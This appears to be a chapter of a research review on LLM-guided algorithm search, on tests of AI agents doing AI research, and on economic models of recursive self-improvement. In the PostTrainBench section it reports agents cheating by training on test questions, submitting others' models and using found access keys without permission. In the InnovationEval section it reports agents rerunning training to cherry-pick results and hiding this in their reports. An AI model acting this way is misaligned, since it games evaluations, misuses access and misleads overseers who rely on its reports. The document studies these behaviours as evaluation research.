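Gideoni and colleagues did this on nine mathematical problems that Google DeepMind had used to demonstrate AlphaEvolve, such as packing 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods:

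- Random sampling sends the language model the same request 2,000 times and keeps the best program.
- Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, then for 20 more while showing the model three randomly chosen programs that ran successfully in the previous round. After ten rounds it starts again from nothing.

Neither method favors high-scoring programs until the final choice. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models, the same instructions and a budget of $20 per problem.

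| Compared with ShinkaEvolve | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Sequential sampling | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Random sampling matched or exceeded ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. ShinkaEvolve still did better than random sampling overall, and the team could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the comparison doesn't establish which method is best. But ShinkaEvolve's careful selection of parents brought no clear advantage over showing the model a few random earlier attempts. The test was otherwise fair to ShinkaEvolve, because the team adjusted its settings to improve its results and one of its creators helped with the runs.

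ShinkaEvolve normally comes with expert hints for the circle problem. It found its best packing in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three runs with neutral instructions. The same hints made both sampling methods perform worse, perhaps because they were written to prevent ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. A new system with tailored instructions can therefore outperform an older one with generic instructions even if its search is no better.

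Changing the problem mattered even more. In one of the nine problems, the program chooses the coefficients of a formula to make a bound as small as possible. AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the comparison lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers allowed the formula twice as many terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Changing the problem could also make results worse. When the researchers limited the size of the circles in the packing problem, all three methods got stuck at the same lower total.

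People set similar limits in searches for reinforcement learning algorithms. In RLDiscover's version of DQN, the search could edit five functions, only three of which affected training. The schedule for random actions and the timing of target network updates were outside those functions, so no search method could have improved either.

Gideoni and colleagues found the same pattern on ten programming problems in optimization, where both sampling methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In six of ten machine learning competitions, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, but random sampling beat it in only two. Seeing earlier attempts therefore helps on some problems, even when the search doesn't favor the best attempts. Larger budgets or expert knowledge can matter too. On a problem about how many spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached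 593, both sampling methods reached 438, and ShinkaEvolve reached 402.

None of these domains is reinforcement learning. Evolution clearly beat random generation in AutoML-Zero, but that is consistent with these results. Random generation there meant combining arbitrary operations, which almost never yields a useful program, whereas a language model's first attempt is often good.

Of the LLM-guided searches described earlier, RLDiscover comes closest to a comparison with plain sampling because it was tested against simplified versions of itself, though these still evolve programs. One version dropped the staged evaluation and the one-function-at-a-time phase. It used the same compute to train every candidate fully, so each search with SAC could try only 13 programs. Across eight combinations of task and algorithm, average fitness was 0.700 for this simplified version and 0.731 for the complete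 method, but the simplified version did better on four of the eight. With SAC alone, the gap was larger, with 0.784 for the complete method and 0.700 for the simplified version.

Confirming differences this small takes a lot of compute. The final fitness varied by about 0.05 between repeated searches with the complete method on HalfCheetah. With that much variation, a team would need about 44 searches per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 between two methods on one task. At 87 GPU-hours per search, that is more than 3,800 GPU-hours per method. A large advantage for evolution over sampling would take far fewer searches to detect, so even five with each method would be informative.

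The same experiment would also test another argument for evolved algorithms, that separate searches keep finding the same mechanism. For example, 16 of RLDiscover's 17 winning SAC programs use a robust critic loss. Programs sampled independently from the language model would show how often it proposes this change without selection. If half of them contained it, its presence in 16 of the 17 winners would be good evidence that it improves learning, but if 95% did, the winners would be no different from the rest in this respect.

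## How much of AI research can AI systems do now?

People did much of the work around these searches, whichever method the computer used. In the 2021 search for loss functions, people chose the question, the search language, the training environments and the fitness score, and they interpreted the results. The computer proposed programs, tested them and selected the best. AI systems can now do some of the human share too, with uneven results:

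| Work | Who did it in 2021 | AI systems in recent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | people | seldom tested; worse than researchers at judging research proposals |
| Defining which programs are possible | people | mostly unnecessary, because the systems write ordinary code |
| Choosing the test tasks and the score | people | able to build their own tests, but probably less efficient without a given score |
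| Proposing, running and comparing experiments | the computer | as good as human experts or better on short tasks with a clear score |
| Interpreting the results | people | unreliable |

A search for a loss function covers only a small part of AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks at a leading AI company in six categories. It is modeled on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy by their tasks. One category includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large computing clusters healthy and keeping public services stable.

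Epoch AI rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it from start to finish with little or no human involvement). A 3 means AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and a 4 means it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. On this scale, the computer in the 2021 search would get a 5 for proposing mutations and a 0 for choosing environments. Epoch AI describes its ratings as subjective and warns that a list based on human jobs could miss future AI progress that comes about differently. Direct tests are firmer evidence, but each covers only a few of the tasks.

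### Raising one score in ten hours

The systems in these tests are AI agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code and usually for searching the web. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a base model, meaning a language model that has only learned to predict text, and ten hours on one H100 graphics processor to train it to do well on a particular benchmark. The agents got no starter code or training data and chose their own methods. The study paired each of four base models with each of seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations.

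Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average. The table compares the models it trained with the untrained base models and with the versions their developers trained to follow instructions. All figures are percentages, averaged over the four base models.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, with a more helpful prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Developers' version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
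| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Opus 4.6 tripled the models' average score by training them, but much of that gain may come from teaching them to answer in the right format. On the science questions, for example, the untrained models scored 8.5%, although guessing would give 25%. A prompt with worked examples and no chat formatting raised the untrained models' overall average to 18.1%. The models Opus 4.6 trained averaged 5.1 points higher than that, but all of this lead came from function calling, where a model has to write a correct instruction for a piece of software. On the other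 six benchmarks combined, they did slightly worse than the untrained models with the better prompt.

In a few cases, agents trained a model to a higher score than its developer had. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Rank and colleagues point out that Google was training the model for many skills, while the agent was training it for only one.

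Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, submitting a model that someone else had already trained, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. When a language model acting as judge detected cheating, the agent received the untrained model's score.

Progress was fast at the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, reached 17.1%. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are better evidence about the rate of progress than about current ability.

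### Choosing which experiments to run

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates choosing experiments from programming them. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports the results. The model under test then decides what to try next. The eight tasks include selecting training data for language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of processor time.

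The human comparison is unusually strong. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, paid them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours, and gave them the same programming agent and budget as the models. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. If the expert who made that attempt needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

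Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, averaged over its attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Opus 5.5 therefore probably chose experiments better than the best of a few experts, though perhaps only slightly. Each attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human expert, including computing costs.

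The frontier models' multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores, relative to the expert's, have doubled every 14.6 months over both periods.

Both trends can be right, because improvement usually slows within a run. Suppose an expert reaches 98% of the final score after 10 hours and spends the other 30 hours on the last 2%. A model that ends its 40 hours at 98% has a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25, while one that ends at 100% has a multiplier of 1. A result only 2% better quadruples the multiplier. The multiplier is the right measure of how much computing a model saves, but it makes the improvement in results look larger than it is.

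Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model check 540 final submissions for originality, and it found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either. Of those, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published methods and 8% modified a published method. A task of this length apparently doesn't require invention, so it can't show whether models are worse than people at inventing.

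The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. In the strongest human attempts, the expert first measured how much scores varied between identical training runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed. Many of the evolutionary searches had the same weakness.

Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score in four of the tasks to test how much the results depend on it. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057, but with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had been able to see the score, so the comparison understates how well the models would do against experts who couldn't.

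When no score was available, both models built their own tests in almost every run, a job that people did in 2021. Opus 5.0 often used public data that it predicted would resemble the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data for testing, and these tests were often poor guides to the hidden score. The newer model, Opus 5.0, seems to have been better at choosing what to measure.

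### Answering an open question

Many research questions have no score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two such questions using a method they call shadow evaluation. The agent works on the central question of a paper that is finished but not yet public. The researchers who wrote that paper then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders know the subject better than most reviewers would.

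Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two research questions. The first was how a language model's personas are structured and how to control them. The second was how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data no longer resemble the data it was meant to handle. Claude had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on language-model use, and further credits for experiments.

The AI system completed the engineering, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty rented processors and wrote up the results. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite, but did none of the research. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

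The graders rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own first attempts. The agents then went wrong by testing those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropping them too soon. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could work.

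The setup included an automated reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Its objections largely matched those of the human graders. The two agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, in case the original software had caused the failures. This agent found a real dataset in which the data had changed, an improvement on the first run, which used mostly artificial changes. Otherwise it failed in similar ways. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one thoroughly.

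The graders may have been biased against the papers, because they knew an AI system had written them, had already answered the same questions their own way, and coauthored the evaluation. Several members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. But bias is unlikely to fully explain the rejections, since the automated reviewer found many of the same faults and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

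The sample of only two questions is a bigger problem. If agents could write an acceptable paper on 30% of such questions, they would still fail on both 49% of the time. These results are strong evidence against near-certain success but can't rule out occasional success. The detailed record of how the agents failed is more informative than the two scores.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test closer to the searches for reinforcement learning algorithms. In InnovationEval, agents had to invent a better way to train a language model that had already been trained to predict text. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor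 time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

Fable 5's method did not improve performance. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the changes that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

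Both agents also reran nearly identical training and kept the result that happened to score best. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only briefly in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its own. Anyone who wants to use such results has to check each one, which uses up some of the time saved. The shadow evaluations found no significant cheating, possibly because those agents had no score to maximize.

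Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably had the SDPO paper in their training data and showed signs of having memorized it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the published result, nor did Fable 5 when given the paper's full text. The agents therefore had trouble making a known idea work as well as coming up with a new one.

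InnovationEval so far consists of this one task, and its standard for success was high. SDPO is in the literature because it worked, while many ideas that people tried at the same time presumably failed. A typical researcher with 3,000 hours of processor time might not find anything as good either. POISE, the system by Xia and colleagues, was tested against a lower standard, because it only had to improve on its starting algorithm.

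### What is a pass in peer review worth?

The AI Scientist does more of the research work usually done by people than any other system in this report. It generates a research idea, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyzes the data and writes the paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that one of the system's papers passed the first round of review at a major machine learning conference's workshop, which accepts 70% of submissions.

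According to Kirgis and colleagues, the developers submitted three papers. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it as agreed beforehand. If each paper had only a 30% chance of passing, there would be a 66% chance that at least one passed. One success could therefore come from papers much weaker than the workshop's usual submissions.

Peer review is also noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. The AI Scientist shows that a system can get through every stage of a small project and write a passable paper, but the result is little evidence of how often it succeeds or whether its findings matter.

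### Why do the results differ?

| Project | How people measured success | Budget per attempt | Sample | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank and colleagues | benchmark score | 10 hours on one processor | 28 combinations | 23.2%, against 51.1% for the developers |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | hidden test score | 40 processor-hours | 8 tasks | 2.3 times the best expert's efficiency |
| Owen and Bye | gain relative to a published method | 3,000 processor-hours | 1 task | 15% of the gain, for models that had not seen the paper |
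| Kirgis and colleagues | grades from the original authors | 6 days | 2 questions | 2 out of 6 |
| Clune | workshop reviewers | not reported | 3 papers | 1 above the threshold |

Newer models explain some of the differences, since Opus 5.5 was tested only in TasteVal. But Opus 4.8 was tested in both TasteVal and the shadow evaluations. Its compute multiplier was 0.84, which made it nearly as efficient as the best human experts, yet both of its papers were clearly rejected. The kind of task must account for much of that difference.

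A model can recover from mistakes quickly when it can see its score. Scoring in TasteVal typically takes less than 10 minutes, so a model soon learns that an idea is bad and can try another. In the shadow evaluations, a failed experiment could mean that the idea was wrong or that the experiment was too weak to show anything. The agents kept concluding that the idea was wrong when it was at least as likely that the experiment was too weak.

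How much research AI systems can do depends on how original the work must be, as well as how easily the results can be checked. InnovationEval also had a score, but its agents had to match a successful invention, while a model in TasteVal could do well by combining known methods sensibly.

The length of the work seems less important in itself. More time helps when the agent can use each result to decide what to do next. Prime Intellect ran agents for up to eight days to speed up the training of a small language model, and Kirgis and colleagues cite the company's work on such models as a case of agents beating expert human performance. The agents in the shadow evaluations had six days and didn't use them well.

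In every project except The AI Scientist, people chose the question, and choosing it well can be most of the work. Jaffe and Sherburn spent an average of 30 hours designing and building each task, and checked that progress was possible in 40 hours on one processor. A researcher starting a new project can't be sure that progress is possible with the time and hardware available.

### Is judgment the missing part?

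*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), an essay on the shadow evaluations, concludes that agents lack the judgment for such work. Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to speed up narrow tasks with a clear measure of success, such as making AI systems more efficient, but they don't expect this to produce rapid progress in every area. They call their findings tentative.

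The most direct evidence on how well AI systems choose what to study comes from Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) in *TASTE*, a separate project from TasteVal. They had experienced researchers compare proposals for AI safety research and kept 92 pairs on which people tended to agree. Claude Fable 5 picked the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. A coin toss would give 50%, and with 92 pairs a score can easily be off by 5 points, so the model was barely better than guessing. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked best, so the researchers' preferences may themselves be wrong.

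The shadow evaluations point to a somewhat different weakness. The agents started with ideas that experts liked, but their main failure was in testing those ideas fairly and knowing when to start over. A person checking in once a day might supply some of that judgment. If so, agents could already contribute a lot to open-ended research, even though they can't do it alone. Neither project measured how much a little supervision would help.

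The argument that the gap is closing relies mainly on TasteVal. The doubling time of three months is very short. The two models that worked without a visible score lost similar shares of their efficiency, so there is no sign that progress is slower on messier tasks. The trend may also understate what the laboratories could achieve, because they may not yet be training models specifically to choose good experiments.

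Results from other tests also suggest rapid improvement. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a report on training an image classifier as fast as possible, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened an existing training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI systems on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including planning research projects. AI failed every task in a smaller attempt in February, but in October Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October test had 11 tasks and that the answer to whether AI can do the staff's jobs was "not yet".

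AI systems are improving more slowly at predicting the results of experiments, askill that would save work, since a researcher who can foresee a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half of the gap in accuracy between assuming that the last score will repeat and the best prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030.

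The three-month doubling time is also based on models spanning less than a year, and it applies to work on questions that people had already chosen and made measurable. There is no comparable measured trend for choosing questions or deciding when to abandon an approach. Kapoor and Narayanan plan to repeat the shadow evaluations regularly with new models, which would begin to provide data for one.

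## Would automated algorithm discovery speed up its own progress?

The argument that it would has four premises:

1. AI systems can find better learning algorithms.
2. Better learning algorithms produce better AI systems.
3. Better AI systems find further algorithms faster.
4. The gains from each round outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

If the first three hold, there is a feedback loop, but this is not unusual, since engineers also use computers to design better computers. Whether progress accelerates depends on the fourth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even if machines did all the research, progress could slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough. A machine smarter than any person would therefore not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, although the computer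 scientist I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that it "unquestionably" would. They use the term self-sustaining acceleration for progress that keeps getting faster even though people add no more researchers or computers.

No part of the 2021 search used a reinforcement learning agent, so discovering DQNReg could not improve the next search. POISE came closer to speeding up its own progress, because it used a language model to look for better ways to train language models. But its algorithms trained only a small model, while the much larger Gemini 3 Pro wrote the proposals. For POISE's discoveries to speed up its own search, someone would have to use one of them to train the next Gemini.

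### How much does one saving compound?

One of AlphaEvolve's discoveries cut the time needed to train Gemini, the family of models it runs on, by 1%. Whitfill and Wu (2025) cite this result in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* as an example of AI improving itself.

A 1% saving in training time compounds very slowly. If each 1% saving makes the search for further savings 1% more productive, the second saving is 1.01%, the third is 1.02%, and so on. After ten rounds, training takes 10.0% less time, compared with 9.6% less without this feedback, so the feedback adds only about 0.4 percentage points.

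Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%. A common estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. Matching that pace would take about 109 savings of 1% a year, or one every three or four days. AlphaEvolve's result shows that the loop exists, but a single result is little evidence of how strong the loop could become if AI systems improved many parts of training at once.

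### When does progress accelerate?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a simple growth model that economists also apply to other technologies:

g = α S^λ A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which here means how efficiently AI software uses computing power. S is the amount of research effort, g is the growth rate of A, and α is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology improves.

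The values λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32 appear in *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation. With these values, growth would fall to 11% of its original rate if efficiency rose a thousandfold while the number of researchers stayed the same. A laboratory would need about 250 times as many researchers to keep growth constant.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so S rises in proportion to A. The model becomes

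g = α A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort, is above 1. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, r is 1.25, so growth accelerates, but slowly. By the time efficiency has risen a thousandfold, the growth rate is 74% higher than at the start. If β were 0.5 instead, r would be 0.8 and the growth rate would halve over the same rise in efficiency.

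The ratio r is easier to estimate than λ and β separately. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is 1.

The figure of 1.25 comes from a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, who estimated the returns for several kinds of software, including computer vision and computer chess. Whitfill and Wu call that study's evidence imperfect and mixed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that returns may be high enough for explosive growth but that the evidence is inconclusive. Eth and Davidson examined the same question for the research group Forethought in 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both studies imply that better software does not accelerate software progress if the number of human researchers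 is fixed. Acceleration would require AI systems to add research effort.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises two problems with the existing estimates. First, they measure how efficiently software uses compute in training, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how efficiently finished models run. Nobody knows whether research improves both at the same rate. Second, computing power also grew rapidly in the years the data cover, so some of the apparent gains from better software may have come from more compute. If growing compute explained more than a fifth of the measured growth rate, r would fall from 1.25 to below 1, which could change the conclusion.

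### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the whole loop with current data. They multiply three quantities, and progress in algorithms sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1:

- the returns to research effort, which they put at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year
- the gain in capability from more efficient algorithms, which they put at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a score that combines many benchmarks) each time efficiency grows by a factor of 2.72
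- the gain in research productivity from one more point on that index

The last quantity would have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the loop to sustain acceleration. The team estimates that it has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. That makes the product about 0.59, below the required 1, so the loop is too weak. They call this a rough calculation and think the loop is getting stronger.

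A loop below the threshold can still speed up research a great deal. Suppose people triple the efficiency of training. Models gain about 7 points on the index, which makes research 1.9 times as productive and eventually leads to another 1.9-fold gain in efficiency. The next gain is about 1.5-fold, then 1.2-fold, and so on. The gains shrink each time, but together they turn the original threefold improvement into about a 14-fold one. Above the threshold, each gain would be larger than the last.

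The conclusion also depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and estimates vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list figures from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year for the largest models. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold. The table shows what each figure would imply if research effort still tripled every year and the other numbers stayed the same:

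| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Implied returns to research | Productivity gain per point needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of training only, for the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| First stage of training only, as used in the calculation | 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1.63 | 9% |
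| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With sixfold progress, the current estimate of 9% would be almost exactly at the threshold, and with tenfold progress it would exceed the threshold. This wouldn't show that self-sustaining acceleration has begun, because research effort may have grown more than threefold in the same period, which would lower the returns again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. But the conclusion that acceleration has not yet begun depends on numbers that outsiders can't measure well.

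The feedback loop could also be strong for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI can improve only one of two parts of training. If each part accounts for half the cost, AI can cut the total by at most half. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, a routine that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Searches like AlphaEvolve work best on parts with a clear score, so they may produce a burst of progress that ends when other parts account for most of the cost.

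AI could likewise improve quickly at research with a clear score without improving much at other work. The tests of AI research described earlier suggest this, since models do well on TasteVal's scored tasks but failed the shadow evaluations of open-ended research. If scored work is enough to find better algorithms, the loop could accelerate with little effect on the wider economy. If open-ended work is also needed, human researchers would limit the loop's speed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this limit as a share of research tasks that only people can do. Running more copies of the same AI doesn't shrink that share, so the paper treats making AI cheaper to run separately from making it able to do new tasks.

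### The compute bottleneck

The growth model treats research effort as a single quantity, but AI research needs both people (or AI systems) to think of ideas and computers to test them. A standard way to combine two inputs is this production function:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research output, K is the computing power available for experiments and L is research labor, human or artificial. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Each input has a weight of one half, so the two are equally important at the start.

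When K and L are both 1, output is also 1. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to 2/(1/K + 1/L). If L grows while K stays at 1, 1/L shrinks towards zero and output approaches 2, so unlimited labor can at most double output. With σ = 0.8, the limit is 16. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

| Research labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
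| 100 times as much | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 | 330 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | no limit | no limit |

When σ is below 1, automated research can speed up progress but can't sustain an acceleration on fixed hardware, unless ideas get easier to find as technology improves. Whitfill and Wu find this exception implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. The temporary gain might still be large. With λ = 0.4, as in the growth model, a 16-fold increase in research output would triple the rate of progress at first, while a doubling would raise it by 32%.

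Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose relative to the price of compute over this period, and the companies used more compute per employee. If compute and labor are easy to substitute, companies should respond strongly to such a change. Doubling the relative price of labor doubles compute per employee if σ = 1 and raises it sixfold if σ = 2.58.

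Whitfill and Wu got two opposite results from the data. When they used compute as the input, σ was 2.58, which would allow labor to replace compute easily. But the largest models grew enormously in those years, so a near-full-size experiment required more and more compute. When they instead used the number of these experiments as the input, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

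Neither answer is reliable. The analysis has only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the team had no direct data on how much compute companies used for research. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments used 90% of research and development compute and final training runs used 10%. The two estimates may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio would not change σ, but a ratio that rose or fell over the years could. The version based on large experiments is especially sensitive to this. The data also describe human researchers, and AI systems might be better or worse than people at getting results from few experiments.

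### What the bottleneck means for algorithm search

Searching for learning algorithms is a clear example of research that needs compute, because every promising candidate needs a training run. Language models have reduced the number of candidates, but the need for testing limits how much compute better proposals can save. If a perfect language model proposed RLDiscover's winning program on its first try, the team would still need about 5.8 GPU-hours to confirm that it works, a fifteenth of the compute used by the whole search. Further savings would require shorter tests, fewer runs or enough trust in the model's prediction to skip the test.

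A researcher who chooses experiments well also gets more from each unit of compute, which the production function can represent as an increase in K. If Claude Opus 5.5's compute multiplier of 2.3 in TasteVal held across a laboratory's research, it would raise the limit in the σ = 0.5 case from 2 to 4.6. Choosing experiments better therefore eases the bottleneck more than adding researchers of the same ability would.

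Researchers can also save compute by testing ideas on small models, but the results may not hold at larger scales. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, gives large gains at high levels of training compute and relatively small ones at low levels. A search that used only small tests might have discarded it. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training has been 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Over five years, that compounds to about 8-fold for small models and 98-fold for the largest, so small tests would have missed much of the progress. Small tests can also overrate an algorithm, as when it exploits a feature of the test that larger models don't share.

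Whitfill and Wu's model includes the number of small experiments that can replace one large experiment. If AI systems became better than people at predicting large results from small ones, the compute bottleneck would ease. POISE doesn't test this, because Xia and colleagues used the same model size for their search and their final comparison.

### What do the laboratories report?

Google DeepMind gave two quite different accounts of its own progress within about six weeks. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development, though AI was automating some components of the work with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to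 about 88% of code changes. The new model scored above the trend, but Google attributed that to more compute and organizational investment.

On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between October 13 and November 18, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people.

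Both accounts can be true if AI helps with many steps but the slower steps still set the overall pace. Faster releases also don't necessarily mean faster growth in capability, because a company can release several variants of one advance. The October finding is better evidence about speed because it rests on a measured trend, but a trend is slow to reflect a recent change.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has looked for an acceleration more directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version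 of the Epoch Capabilities Index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's rough guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

If the rate has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI accounts for 0.8 of the current rate of 2, or 40% of Anthropic's progress. Without AI, the company would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year.

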